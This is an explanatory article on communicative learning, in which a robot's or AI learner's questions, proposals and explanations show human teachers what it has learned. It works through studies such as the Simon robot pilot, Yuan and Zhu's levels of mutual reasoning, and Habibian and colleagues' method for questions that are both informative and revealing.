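# How an AI system's questions, proposals and explanations show people what it believes, and whether this improves their feedback

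## What it means for an AI system's messages to show its state

Communicative learning is an approach to machine learning in which information travels both ways between an AI system and the person who teaches it. The system learns what the person wants from their answers and corrections, while its questions, plans and explanations give the person clues about what it has learned and what it still lacks. Researchers have studied this exchange mostly with robots, and more recently with assistants and agents that run on language models.

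The quality of the clues depends on which messages the system sends. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. Its owner wants it to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table so that they survive a fall. To learn these preferences, the arm shows the owner two movements and asks which one they prefer. After a few answers, it has worked out where to stack the dishes but still has no good estimate of how high to carry them.

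Suppose the arm has learned to stack the dishes but is still unsure how high to move. It could show the owner one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and leaves them in different places. The arm would learn a lot about height from the owner's choice, but the owner would see the stacking vary too and wrongly conclude that the arm has not learned to stack. The arm could instead show two movements that both end in a proper stack, one that stays low and one that starts high and comes down at the end. It would still learn about height from the owner's choice, and the owner could see that it has learned to stack.

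### The loop between learner and teacher

The arm is the learner, the system that a person teaches or corrects. The person is the teacher, or the user where the system is an assistant. Their exchange goes round in a loop:

1. The learner holds beliefs about the task and about what the teacher wants. The arm has a firm estimate for stacking and a loose one for height.
2. The learner sends a message, which is anything the teacher can observe and interpret: a question, an explanation, a gesture, or a proposal (a plan that the teacher can accept or reject before the learner acts on it).
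3. The teacher interprets the message and updates a mental model, meaning the teacher's own idea of what the learner believes.
4. The teacher gives feedback, and the mental model can influence it. An owner who thinks the arm cannot stack may spend the next few rounds on stacking.
5. The learner updates its beliefs from the feedback, and its next message starts from there.

Most research on machine learning tries to close the gap between what the teacher wants and what the learner believes the teacher wants. There is also a gap between what the learner believes and what the teacher thinks it believes. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, measured the two separately. The second gap matters because a teacher who misjudges what a robot has learned will either put it to work too early or keep answering pointless questions after it has finished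 learning. Teachers often get little help in making this judgement. *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026) describes current robot learning as requiring people to supervise constantly and to understand perfectly where the robot has gone wrong.

### Learning from feedback

It is hard for a programmer to write the goal of a task into a machine as a formula. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has a ready equation for safe driving, and an aggressive driver would want a different equation from a defensive one. So the machine infers the formula from what people do and choose.

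The formula is the value function, which many papers call the reward function. It is a set of numbers for how much each goal, or each feature of an outcome, matters to the teacher. For the dish-stacking arm, one number might apply to the height of a movement and another to the distance between the dish and the stack. A negative number for height means that high movements score worse. The system learns from feedback by working out which numbers would make the teacher's choices sensible.

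Feedback can be a demonstration, in which the teacher moves a robot arm through the task by hand. But people find it hard to steer the arm's many joints at once, and what they demonstrate is not always what they want. Habibian and colleagues note that people prefer a self-driving car to take fewer risks than they take when driving. Choosing between two movements is easier than demonstrating one, but the choice gives the robot little information, so it matters a good deal which two movements the robot shows.

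Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learner picks its own questions. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, uses paper shapes to show how well-chosen questions can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. A robot has to learn a word that means "red". The teacher holds up a small red circle and says that the word applies. Seven definitions now fit: red, small, circle, and every combination of these. The word does not apply to a small green circle, which leaves four definitions. It does apply to a large red circle, which leaves "red" and "red circle". The robot can then find out which is right by asking about a small red square. An active learner looks for objects like these, on which the remaining definitions disagree as evenly as possible, because either answer then eliminates about half of them.

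A robot's question can show what it is unsure about. If the robot asks about a green circle straight after a red one, an attentive teacher can guess that it is unsure whether colour matters. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish label queries (is this an example?), demonstration queries (how do you do this?) and feature queries (does this property matter?). A feature query shows the robot's uncertainty more directly, because it asks about the property itself.

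### Mental states and theory of mind

A teacher needs theory of mind to guess what a question implies about the robot that asked it. In *Communicative Learning*, Yuan and Zhu (2023) define theory of mind as the ability to attribute states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to others. A learner can also have a version of this ability. At level 1, it infers the teacher's values from the feedback. At level 2, it also considers what the teacher was trying to teach by choosing that feedback over the alternatives.

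Such guesses depend heavily on what the two parties already both know. Yuan and Zhu borrow an example from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, in which two friends are walking to a library and one points at some bicycles by the wall. If both know that one of the bicycles belongs to the other friend's former boyfriend, the gesture means that he is inside and they might want to go elsewhere. If both know that one of them is the other friend's recently stolen bicycle, the same gesture means that the stolen bicycle is there. A robot's designer therefore cannot determine what a message will convey just by choosing the message.

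A robot learner's "mental state" is its current beliefs, its estimates of the teacher's goals, and its uncertainty about both. The term doesn't imply that the robot is conscious or feels anything. In the system Yuan and colleagues built, the mental state consists of beliefs about three unknowns: the physical surroundings, the person's values, and how useful the person finds different kinds of explanation. A program stores these beliefs as numbers and updates them by formula. The teacher's mental model of the robot can be right or wrong because it can be compared with these stored beliefs.

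### Implicit and explicit messages

The owner of the dish-stacking arm can tell that it has learned to stack only by watching how it moves. In their 2023 review, Habibian and colleagues call this implicit communication, in which the teacher learns about the learner from its behaviour. Sometimes the teacher feels that behaviour through touch. A person who pushes a robot arm towards the table and feels it push back may infer that the arm has not understood the task, and someone walking in a robotic exoskeleton can feel it adapt to their gait. In many of these systems the communication is a side effect, because the designers mainly wanted the robot to learn quickly.

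Explicit messages are meant to inform the teacher. Examples from the review include a sentence that explains a decision, a screen that highlights the places a robot has learned to reach, and a wristband that vibrates when the robot is unsure what to do next. The two kinds can occur together, and the line between them is not sharp, because designers sometimes choose a robot's behaviour for what people will infer from it. For example, some robots exaggerate a movement to make its goal obvious, or repeatedly start to lift a heavy object to show onlookers that they cannot lift it.

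Both kinds of message can mislead. A robot that chooses its questions only for the information they provide will sometimes seem confused about things it has already learned, as the dish-stacking arm does. Explicit messages are easier to read, but they usually translate the system's state into a different form. One method in the review searches for a decision tree, a flowchart of simple choices, that behaves as much as possible like a neural network that has learned a task. People can follow the tree, but a teacher who studies only the tree will miss any more complicated behavior it leaves out.

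### From transparent robots to "communicative learning"

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues (2006) reported from studies with a robot and a computer game that making a machine learner more transparent can change how people teach it, and that the learner benefits. Maya Cakmak, who later worked with Thomaz at Georgia Tech, compared teaching a robot to training a dog, saying that people do both badly because they do not understand how the pupil learns.

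Chao and colleagues tried to supply that understanding through the robot's questions. Their humanoid robot, Simon, had to learn the names of four arrangements of paper shapes, such as a "snowman" made of a small circle above a large one. Simon could not speak. To ask about a new arrangement, it pointed at the piece the teacher should replace, looked towards a group of other pieces, and lit up its ears in the colour of the replacement. In a pilot with nine people, seven saw these gestures. Five of the seven misread them, understanding that Simon needed more examples but not which ones. Some took red ears for anger.

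The five people who misread the gestures did worse than the two who saw none. Their lessons took an average of 32 minutes, compared with 25, and Simon's accuracy afterwards was 71%, compared with 80%. About 30% of their demonstrations taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16%. Chao and colleagues suspect that people without the gestures worked through the possibilities systematically, while the five relied on the robot to keep track because it seemed to be doing so. The two people who read the gestures correctly got Simon to 94% accuracy in 20 minutes. These groups are far too small to support firm conclusions, and none of the differences was statistically significant, but the pilot raises the possibility that a message teachers misread is worse than no message.

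Yuan and colleagues, a group centred on the University of California, Los Angeles, use the name "communicative learning" in their 2022 paper. They argued that research had treated learning from people and explaining decisions to them as separate problems. In work on explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable, an explanation might change what a person thought, but the person's reaction rarely changed how the system made decisions. They wanted a robot that learned from people and explained itself to them at the same time, as they interacted.

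Yuan and Zhu then developed communicative learning into a general theory, which a UCLA dissertation also titled *Communicative Learning* sets out. They compare ordinary machine learning to a scientist observing whatever nature happens to produce, and say that most human learning instead involves a teacher who picks examples to suit the student. The student's messages help the teacher estimate the student's progress accurately and so pick better examples. Yuan and Zhu assume that both parties cooperate and do not deceive each other. This is a reasonable starting point for a theory of teaching, but it takes for granted that the messages reflect what the student believes.

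### The claim, and four ways to check it

The case for messages that show a system's state rests on Yuan and colleagues' claim that a robot should propose the plan it currently rates best, even if another plan would draw a more informative answer. They argue that the teacher will then see what the robot believes, with the robot "hence receiving more helpful supervision". For this to work, the message must first give the teacher a more accurate mental model of the robot, and that model must then lead to better feedback. Simon's gestures failed at the first step for five of seven people.

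Telling where the claim holds requires measuring several outcomes separately. Understanding is how well the teacher's mental model matches the learner's mental state, and researchers can test it by asking people what they think the robot has learned. Teaching is the feedback's effect on the learner, often measured by regret, which is the difference in value between the best possible behaviour and the robot's resulting behaviour. Error-catching is whether the teacher notices that a plan or an answer is wrong. Supervision quality combines teaching and error-catching.

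Trust is an attitude that people report, typically in a questionnaire. It differs from reliance, which is acting on what the system produces. Some of the studies in the 2023 review infer trust from behaviour, such as whether a person lets the robot carry a glass jar, but someone in a hurry may hand over the jar despite serious doubts about the robot. Habibian and colleagues find that communication is generally associated with higher trust, though the measures of trust vary, and they don't claim that this is always the case.

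These outcomes do not always improve together. One of the two people who understood Simon's gestures taught it his last two arrangements perfectly but still said that he did not trust its choice of examples. In a game that Yuan and colleagues ran with robot scouts, detailed explanations gave players a better idea of the robots' values than brief ones did, but they did not clearly improve what the robots learned from the players' feedback, and they made no difference to trust. In an experiment by Diehl and colleagues, described in the 2023 review, people preferred to see a robot's planned movements in augmented reality rather than on a screen, but were no better at spotting the faulty ones.

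Some of the evidence the review cites for better teaching compares robots that choose their questions with robots that ask at random. The robots that choose learn faster, but they would do so even if their teachers understood nothing about them, because the answers contain more information. Faster learning alone therefore doesn't show that people taught better. A cleaner test keeps the learning method the same and changes only what the teacher sees, as Yuan and colleagues did with their explanations. This is harder to do with questions, because changing the question also changes the answer the robot learns from.

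## How a learner and a teacher reason about each other

A robot can learn more from an answer if it can work out why the teacher gave it, and a teacher can give a better answer by knowing what the robot already believes. Yuan and Zhu describe this mutual guessing with six "minds", each of which is a set of facts or beliefs. For the dish-stacking arm they would be:

- the truth, meaning the actual facts about the kitchen and the task
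- the teacher's mind, which includes how the owner wants the dishes handled
- the learner's mind, which holds the arm's own estimates
- the teacher's estimate of the learner's mind, or what the owner thinks the arm has learned
- the learner's estimate of the teacher's mind
- the common mind, which holds what both of them know and know that the other knows

The common mind makes short messages possible. If the teacher and the learner both know what a dog looks like, the teacher can describe a wolf as a dog with a few differences.

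After each message from the teacher, the learner updates its beliefs about the subject and its guess at how the teacher now sees the learner. To interpret the learner's reply, the teacher needs some idea of what a learner in a given state would send. If that idea is wrong, the teacher will misread an accurate message, as people did when they took Simon's red ears for anger.

In principle the guessing could go on forever, with the teacher wondering what the learner thinks the teacher thinks. Yuan and Zhu stop at a learner that knows its teacher is choosing messages to help it, which keeps the computation manageable. They cite experiments suggesting that people don't reason much more deeply than this. They also usually assume that the teacher knows the right answer from the start, which isn't true of an owner who is still deciding how high the dishes should travel.

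### From random examples to chosen ones

Yuan and Zhu use the six minds to sort existing kinds of machine learning by how much the two parties reason about each other. Luyao Yuan's dissertation on the same theory gives these levels:

| Kind of learning | What the teacher does | Does the learner allow for a helpful teacher? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive learning | Nothing; examples arrive at random | No | 0 |
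| Active learning | Answers the learner's questions | No | 0 |
| Machine teaching | Chooses examples to suit the learner | No | 1 |
| Communicative learning | Chooses examples to suit the learner | Yes | 2 |

These levels describe a teacher and a learner together. They are a different scale from level-1 and level-2 theory of mind, which describe only how the learner interprets feedback.

One of the dissertation's examples shows how much the first three kinds can differ. A learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, such as the height above which an owner considers a dish unsafe. Its estimate is the lowest height that anyone has labelled "too high". To get within a thousandth of the right answer, a passive learner needs thousands of random examples. An active learner needs about ten questions, because it can ask about the middle of the remaining range each time. A teacher who knows the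 learner's rule needs to show it only one example, the cut-off itself, labelled "too high".

Active learning is at level 0 because its teacher is an "oracle" who answers each question without wondering why the learner asked it. It therefore doesn't model an owner who concludes from a question that the arm can't stack dishes.

### Identifying a set with one number

Level 2 can do better still when a message, taken literally, leaves several possibilities open. Yuan and Zhu's example has four sets of numbers:

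- A = {1, 2, 3}
- B = {4, 5, 6}
- C = {4, 5}
- D = {1, 2, 4, 6}

The teacher has one of the sets in mind, say C, and can only send numbers that belong to it. A learner that takes messages literally can never rule out B, because B contains everything in C. If the numbers are drawn at random, the learner can only consider B less likely as more of them arrive without a 6. After eight draws that include at least one 5, a learner that started out thinking each set equally likely would still give B a probability of about 4%.

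A learner that knows its teacher is helpful needs just the number 5. It can reason as follows:

1. Only A contains 3, so a helpful teacher would send 3 for A.
2. A 1 or a 2 must therefore mean D, the only other set that contains them.
3. The teacher doesn't need 6 for D, so 6 must mean B.
4. The teacher would have sent 6 for B, so 5 must mean C.

Yuan's dissertation describes two programs that developed their own code like this by playing a similar game together. When the candidates were sets of numbers, the programs identified the right one in 99.1% of unfamiliar games with four candidates and 93.0% with seven.

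But the code only works if both sides use it. If the target is D and the teacher picks one of its numbers at random, half of the possible messages will mislead the learner, because it will interpret 4 as C and 6 as B. A literal learner would still be unsure rather than misled. The two programs could adjust to each other over many games, but a person meeting a new robot has no such history with it.

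### Level 1: feedback as a judgement

The same reasoning applies to a teacher who accepts or rejects plans. Yuan and colleagues worked out the mathematics for their scout robots, which had to infer how much the player valued each of four goals, such as saving time.

At level 1, the robot assumes that the teacher considers each proposal separately, and tends to accept it if the team would do better with it than without it:

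P(accept) = exp(β₁ θ·f₁) / [exp(β₁ θ·f₁) + exp(β₁ θ·f₀)]

Here θ is the value function, a list of weights for the goals. The list f₁ contains the results for each goal over the plans that include the proposal, and f₀ contains the results over the plans that leave it out. The expression θ·f is the sum of the results, each multiplied by its weight. The sensitivity, β₁, is how reliably the teacher picks the better option, and when it is zero the teacher chooses at random.

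After the teacher answers, the robot changes its weights in the direction that makes this answer more likely:

new θ = θ + ηg, where g = β₁(f for the teacher's choice − f the robot expected)

The step size η controls how far the weights move. The expected f is the average of f₁ and f₀, weighted by the probabilities the robot assigned to acceptance and rejection. The robot also keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

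Suppose there are two goals, with weights of (0.5, 0.5). If the teacher accepts a proposal, the team will serve only the first goal, so f₁ is (1, 0). If the teacher rejects it, the team will serve only the second, so f₀ is (0, 1). With a sensitivity of 1, the robot assigns equal probability to acceptance and rejection, and its expected f is (0.5, 0.5). If the teacher accepts, g is (0.5, −0.5), and with a step size of 0.2 the weights become (0.6, 0.4). If the teacher rejects, they become (0.4, 0.6). The weights would have changed less if the robot had assigned a higher probability to the teacher's answer.

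### Level 2: why the teacher chose this feedback

People often learn from what a speaker could have said but didn't. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who says they like "warm" coffee. The listener understands that the speaker doesn't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot". Linguists call this a pragmatic reading, as opposed to a literal one.

A level-2 robot reads feedback in this way. It assumes that the teacher knows how a level-1 robot would react to each possible answer, and prefers the answer that would bring its weights closest to the true ones:

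q(m) is proportional to exp(−β₂ ‖θ + ηg(m) − θ*‖²)

In this formula, q(m) is the probability of the teacher giving feedback m, θ* is the true set of weights, and the double bars measure the distance between the true weights and those the robot would end up with. A second sensitivity, β₂, controls how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful answer.

Suppose the true weights in the example are (0.9, 0.1). If the teacher accepts the proposal, the robot's estimate will be (0.6, 0.4), a squared distance of 0.18 from the truth. If the teacher rejects it, the estimate will be (0.4, 0.6), a squared distance of 0.50. With β₂ set to 5, a teacher who thinks about the robot's learning accepts with probability 0.83. A teacher who only judges the proposal, with a sensitivity of 1, accepts with probability 0.69.

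The level-2 robot makes the level-1 change and then adds a second one:

new θ = θ + ηg(m) + 2β₂η²[g(m) − average g]

The average covers all the answers the teacher could have given, weighted by q. The robot can't calculate q exactly because it doesn't know the true weights, so it uses its level-1 estimate in their place. In the example, after the teacher accepts, a level-2 robot estimates the weights as about (0.76, 0.24), much closer to the truth than the level-1 robot's (0.6, 0.4).

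With a single yes-or-no answer, the second change always points the same way as the first, so the level-2 robot just takes a larger step. But the scouts made three proposals in each round and the teacher responded to them together, which allowed eight combinations of answers. Comparing the chosen combination with the other seven can change the direction of the step as well as its size.

The two kinds of teacher can give opposite answers. Suppose the robot's estimate has moved too far, to (0.9, 0.1), while the true weights are (0.6, 0.4), and it makes the same proposal again. A teacher who only judges the proposal still slightly favours it, and accepts with probability 0.55. A teacher who thinks about how the robot will learn from the answer wants to move its estimate back toward the true weights, and rejects with probability 0.74. Rejection would move a level-1 robot's estimate to (0.76,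 0.24) and a level-2 robot's to about (0.60, 0.40), which happens to match the true weights almost exactly.

The scout experiment can't show whether level 2 helped in practice, because the robots used the same learning method for every player.

### Learning from the examples a teacher leaves out

The level-2 rule came from work on a learner that studies examples. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compared a learner using this rule with an ordinary learner in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*.

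Each round of their method starts with a random batch of labelled examples, usually 20. The learner reports a number for each one, calculated from its current settings. The teacher uses these numbers to estimate which example would bring the learner closest to the right settings, and picks that one. An ordinary learner adjusts its settings to fit the chosen example. The teacher-aware learner does this too, and then makes a second adjustment by comparing the chosen example with the rest of the batch:

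new ν = ν − ηg(chosen) − 2βη²[g(chosen) − average g]

Here ν stands for the settings, and g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error on an example rises fastest. The average weights each example by how likely the learner thought the teacher was to choose it. The number β is the learner's confidence that the teacher chooses well. If β is zero, the second adjustment disappears and the learner becomes an ordinary learner.

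Yuan and colleagues' main theorem proves that, under three conditions, this learner makes at least as much progress in a round as an ordinary learner. The chosen example must also look best to the learner after its first adjustment, it must point the learner towards the right settings better than the runner-up does, and β must be large enough. In the proof, a large β makes the learner so sure of the teacher's choice that the second adjustment shrinks to almost nothing. The theorem therefore gives some protection against doing worse than an ordinary learner, but it does not show how much faster this learner will be, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as provably faster.

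A second result shows that, over a whole course of lessons, the teacher-aware learner finishes no later than the ordinary one, apart from a small error. This requires that each batch represent the full data well and that a learner starting a lesson closer to the truth also finish it closer.

The evidence for a speed-up comes from simulations. Yuan and colleagues tested the learner on predicting numbers, sorting images, simplifying equations and working out the rewards on a map, repeating each experiment with 20 random starting points. The teacher-aware learner clearly outperformed an ordinary learner with the same teacher. It had usually settled on a good solution within 2,000 rounds, by which point the ordinary learner had made only limited progress on most tasks. It did well even when given only one of the rejected examples. The ordinary learner did only modestly better with a helpful teacher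 than with random examples, so most of the benefit came from the learner taking the teacher's helpfulness into account.

Some of the speed-up may come from larger steps. Every method used the same step size, 0.001. In one ten-class sorting task without images, β was 60,000, which multiplies the second adjustment by 0.12. The difference inside the brackets is small when the teacher's choice is predictable, but the teacher-aware learner could still move much further in each round. A fairer test would also let the ordinary learner use its best step size.

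### Teaching by demonstration

Researchers have developed similar ideas for robots that learn by watching. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a value function from demonstrations, and usually assumes the person does the task about as well as possible. But the best way to do a task can be a poor way to teach it. In an example Yuan borrows in the dissertation, an experienced cook preparing a chicken alone works as efficiently as possible, but one teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat.

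Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe an experiment in which people had to cross a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group only had to reach the goal, while another was also asked to show an observer which colours were safe. A standard algorithm estimated the value of the tiles more accurately from the second group's routes.

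Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the interaction between a person and a robot as a game. Both aim to maximize the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. In Yuan's account, the person chooses a demonstration by balancing how much reward it earns against how closely its features match those that the true value function would typically produce. The robot then learns from it as it would from any other demonstration. Yuan puts the method at level 1 because the teacher thinks about the learner, but the learner doesn't allow for this.

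That seems too narrow, because level 1 describes only one way of playing the game. Ho and Griffiths describe it as a general class of games, from which researchers can derive strategies such as asking for information or moving in a way that reveals a goal. A robot that took into account that the person was teaching it could play the same game at level 2.

In Fisac and colleagues' pragmatic-pedagogic value alignment, the person acts partly to teach the robot (the pedagogic half), and the robot interprets those actions as teaching (the pragmatic half). Yuan and colleagues note that this approach resembles theirs but assumes that the person knows the robot's value function throughout and that there are only a few values to learn.

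### When the teacher is not what the learner expects

A level-2 learner relies on its teacher being cooperative and on its own idea of how that teacher behaves. The second turns out to matter more in Yuan and colleagues' simulations. They tried an adversarial teacher, who always picked the least useful example in the batch but never gave a false label. A learner that knew this could make β negative and still learn well, while an ordinary learner barely improved. The choice of a useless example is informative to a learner that knows why the teacher made it. (False messages are a different problem, since they corrupt the literal meaning too.)

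With a random teacher, the learner's awareness of the teacher brought no benefit. The learner expected help and looked for meaning in choices that had none. The two-goal example shows how this can happen. If the true weights are (0.9, 0.1) and the teacher rejects the proposal by accident, a level-1 robot moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6). A level-2 robot moves to (0.24, 0.76), because it assumes that the teacher meant the rejection to be informative.

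Yuan and colleagues asked people to teach a learner which squares on a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. In each round, the person saw ten arrows, each suggesting a move from one square to the next, and picked the one that would help the learner most. Everyone taught both an ordinary learner and a teacher-aware one. On all five maps, the teacher-aware learner learned more accurate values and earned more reward, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. It still did worse with people than with the machine teacher it had been designed for. The formula evidently captures part of how people choose examples.

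The screen showed the participants the learner's current estimate for every square, so, unlike many teachers, they didn't have to work out what it believed from its behaviour.

People adapt their feedback to what they think a learner knows. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues in which people trained either a complete beginner or an agent that already knew the best route. People gave the beginner a high reward for a fairly good move, but gave the expert a low reward or even a penalty for the same move, because it already knew a better one. In other experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people use rewards to tell a learner that it is heading in the right direction. A learner that treats each reward as the fixed value of an action will misunderstand both kinds of teaching.

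MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm around this finding. It treats feedback as a comparison between an action and the agent's current behaviour, so the same action can receive praise early and criticism later. Yuan and colleagues gave their scouts one model of human feedback for everybody, but they suggest that future robots could adapt the model to each person.

Even a cooperative teacher who follows the level-2 formula can give harmful feedback if they are wrong about what the robot believes. When the true weights are (0.6, 0.4) and the robot has overshot to (0.9, 0.1), a teacher who knows this will probably reject its proposal. A teacher who thinks the robot is still at (0.5, 0.5) expects acceptance to move it exactly to the true weights, and accepts with probability 0.60. But acceptance actually moves a level-1 robot to (0.96, 0.04). A level-2 robot moves to the limit, with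 practically no weight left on the second goal, because it assumes that the teacher knew its starting weights.

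## Choosing questions that show what the learner knows

A teacher who is wrong about what a robot believes can make the robot's estimates worse while trying to help, and the robot's own questions may have misled them. Chao and colleagues considered active learning transparent by nature, because the learner asks about whatever it is unsure of. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian and colleagues argue that this transparency is lost when the robot considers only how much it will learn from the answer. They call a question informative if the robot expects to learn a lot from it, and revealing if it shows the teacher what the robot does and does not know. Their robot looks for questions that are both.

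### Why an informative question can mislead

To find informative questions, they use a rule that Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, recommend. At any moment the robot considers many sets of weights possible. The rule scores a question by how much its answer should reduce this uncertainty:

information gain = H(weights) − average H(weights after the answer)

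H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and the average covers the answers the person might give. The rule favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give easily, and it gives a score of zero to any question that shows the same movement twice.

The trouble comes from requiring questions to have unpredictable answers. Suppose the dish-stacking arm has nearly finished learning. It estimates that the owner dislikes stacking error (the distance between a dish and the stack) and height, with weights of −0.6 and −0.8, and has little uncertainty about the balance between the two. If each movement is written as (stacking error, height), the arm might offer a choice between (0, 0.8), which stacks the dish but carries it high, and (0.8, 0.2), which stays low but misses the stack. Both score −0.64, so the arm can't predict which the owner will pick.

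If the owner chooses according to the level-1 formula with a sensitivity of 1, the arm learns about eight times as much from the answer as from a choice between two properly stacked movements at heights of 0.2 and 0.8. The arm can already guess that the owner would take the low one of those two.

Yet the arm has already learned enough to choose a good movement. A movement at (0, 0.2) beats both of the options it shows, whatever the exact balance. An owner who sees only those two bad movements can't tell this and may conclude that the arm has learned nothing.

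*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which the robot's knowledge improves but the behaviour it shows people does not. The rule for choosing questions favours options that the robot's best estimate rates equally, and as that estimate approaches the truth, those options look mediocre to the person as well.

How often informative questions mislead people has to be tested. Habibian and colleagues wrote in their 2021 preprint that onlookers "often" find such questions misleading, but the abstract of the 2022 published version says only that they "may".

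### How people read a question

To ask a revealing question, a robot needs a short description of what it has learned. Its full belief assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, which is too much to convey, so Habibian and colleagues summarise it through behaviour. The robot takes the sets of weights it considers plausible, works out the best movement for each, and measures the features of those movements. The average of each feature describes what the robot would do if deployed now, and the standard deviation shows how unsure it is.

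An arm that has learned that it should stack the dishes, but not how high to carry them, might have the state (0, 0.5; 0, 0.3). The first two numbers are the averages for stacking error and height, and the last two are their spreads. An arm that is uncertain about both might have (0.4, 0.5; 0.4, 0.3).

The robot also needs to predict what a person will conclude from a question. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned:

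P(Q | z) is proportional to exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here z is a state the robot might be in, and μ and σ are the averages and spreads of the features across the movements in question Q. The closer μ and σ are to z, the more likely the person thinks a robot in that state would be to ask Q. The person starts with a prior belief about the robot's state and multiplies it by this likelihood for each of the last k questions.

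The table applies the model to two questions about the dishes. The person initially thinks the two states above are equally likely, and the constants that make each state's probabilities add up to one are assumed to be equal.

| Question | Movements shown | Averages; spreads | Squared distance from "knows stacking" | Squared distance from "unsure of both" | Belief in "knows stacking" after one question | After three like it |
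|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.5; 0.4, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| B | (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.5; 0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

If the arm knows how to stack, the owner will be fairly sure of this after three questions like B, but fairly sure of the opposite after three like A.

The size of these shifts depends on the units, because the formula has no sensitivity setting like the β₁ of the level-1 model. If the designer measured both features from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a single question would make the owner practically certain. The summary also ignores which feature values occur together, so a choice between a high stacked movement and a low unstacked one has the same averages and spreads as question A.

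The model also simplifies a real teacher by assuming that the person treats the robot's state as fixed over the last k questions, so they don't use their own recent answers to judge what the robot has learned. A real owner who has just chosen the stacked dishes twice has good reason to think the arm has learned about stacking, whatever it asks next.

### Balancing the two aims

The combined robot picks the question with the highest total score:

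score = information gain + λ × b(z*)

The robot's actual state is z*, and b(z*) is how strongly the person will believe the robot is in that state after seeing the question. The weight λ sets how much revealing the state matters. When λ is zero, the robot asks purely informative questions, and when it is very high, the robot asks purely revealing ones. Habibian and colleagues suggest starting with λ = 1. The two aims don't necessarily count equally at that value, because one term measures information and the other measures belief, and the belief in any one state depends on how many states the model distinguishes.

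A robot that chooses questions only to reveal what it knows learns slowly. Once it is fairly confident, the spreads in its estimates are small, so its most revealing question shows two nearly identical movements, and it learns little from the teacher's choice between them.

But the aims don't always conflict. Suppose the arm has learned that the weight on stacking error is −0.71 and assigns equal probabilities to −0.71 and 0.71 for the weight on height. With the same choice formula as before, the answer to question A provides 0.029 bits of information and the answer to B provides 0.032 (one bit is the information in a coin toss). B is therefore both more informative and more revealing. When many questions are about equally informative, the robot can choose the most revealing one and lose almost no information.

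Habibian and colleagues prove that a robot that combines both aims moves towards purely revealing questions as it learns. Each answer leaves less to find out, so the information gain of even the most informative question shrinks towards zero, while the term that rewards revealing what the robot has learned does not. A robot arm that has nearly finished learning will therefore offer a choice between two good movements instead of two bad ones. Such questions come close to proposing the robot's current best plan, which Yuan and colleagues would have a robot do from the start. The proof assumes that the teacher's preferences never change and that every answer is consistent with them.

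### Testing whether people can read the questions

Habibian and colleagues first tested the reading model on its own, in an online survey of 50 people. A robot arm was learning three preferences: how high to move, how far to stay from a ball, and whether to finish above a bowl. Each person watched six sets of three questions. The robot was unsure only about height in half the sets, and about both height and distance from the ball in the other half. After each set, people rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot seemed to understand each preference.

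Respondents correctly identified what the robot was uncertain about in both cases. When only height was uncertain, they rated it clearly below the other two, and when height and the ball were uncertain, they rated both clearly below the bowl (p < .001). However, all of the questions came from the purely revealing robot. The survey shows that people can interpret questions designed to reveal what the robot has learned, but it didn't compare these with informative questions.

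A second survey of 50 people tested whether it is better to reveal one thing at a time. One robot varied both height and distance from the ball in each question, and another varied only one of them. People understood both robots about equally well (p = .66). But the robot had only three preferences to ask about, and Habibian and colleagues expect that varying everything at once may stop working as the number grows. In person, some people already found it hard to answer when one option had the right height and the other had the right stacking, because they didn't know which to judge.

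The simulations compared the combined robot with three others, which asked informative, revealing or random questions. In each of two settings, a robot arm and a self-driving car, 100 simulated users with different preferences answered 20 questions. They could answer "I don't know".

| Robot's questions | How well users understood the robot | How fast the robot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Poorly | Slowly |
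| Informative | Poorly, about the same as random | Fast |
| Revealing | Well | Slowly, about the same as random |
| Combined | Well | Fast |

The combined robot's questions were also slightly easier to answer than the informative robot's. Changing λ from 0.5 to 1,000 moved the combined robot's behaviour smoothly between the two extremes, and even at 0.5 it revealed more than the informative robot. Users who remembered only the latest question never improved their understanding, but remembering three questions was enough for them to improve.

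The learning results are evidence that a robot can ask questions that show what it knows without learning slowly. The results on users' understanding are weaker, because the simulated users interpreted questions using exactly the model that the robot used to choose them, and real people might not.

### Two studies with a real robot

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. Each person taught every task twice, once to the informative robot and once to the combined one, without knowing which was which. After eight questions, the robot showed them what it had learned.

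People rated the two robots' final behaviour about equally (p = .233), but they found the combined robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing and more focused on particular parts of the task (p < .01 for each). The combined robot's questions also moved steadily closer to its final behaviour, as the proof predicts, while the informative robot's questions often stayed far from its own. The survey also asked whether the robot had improved over time and whether it kept asking about things it seemed to know already. Both items bear directly on the argument, but the replies were too inconsistent to analyse.

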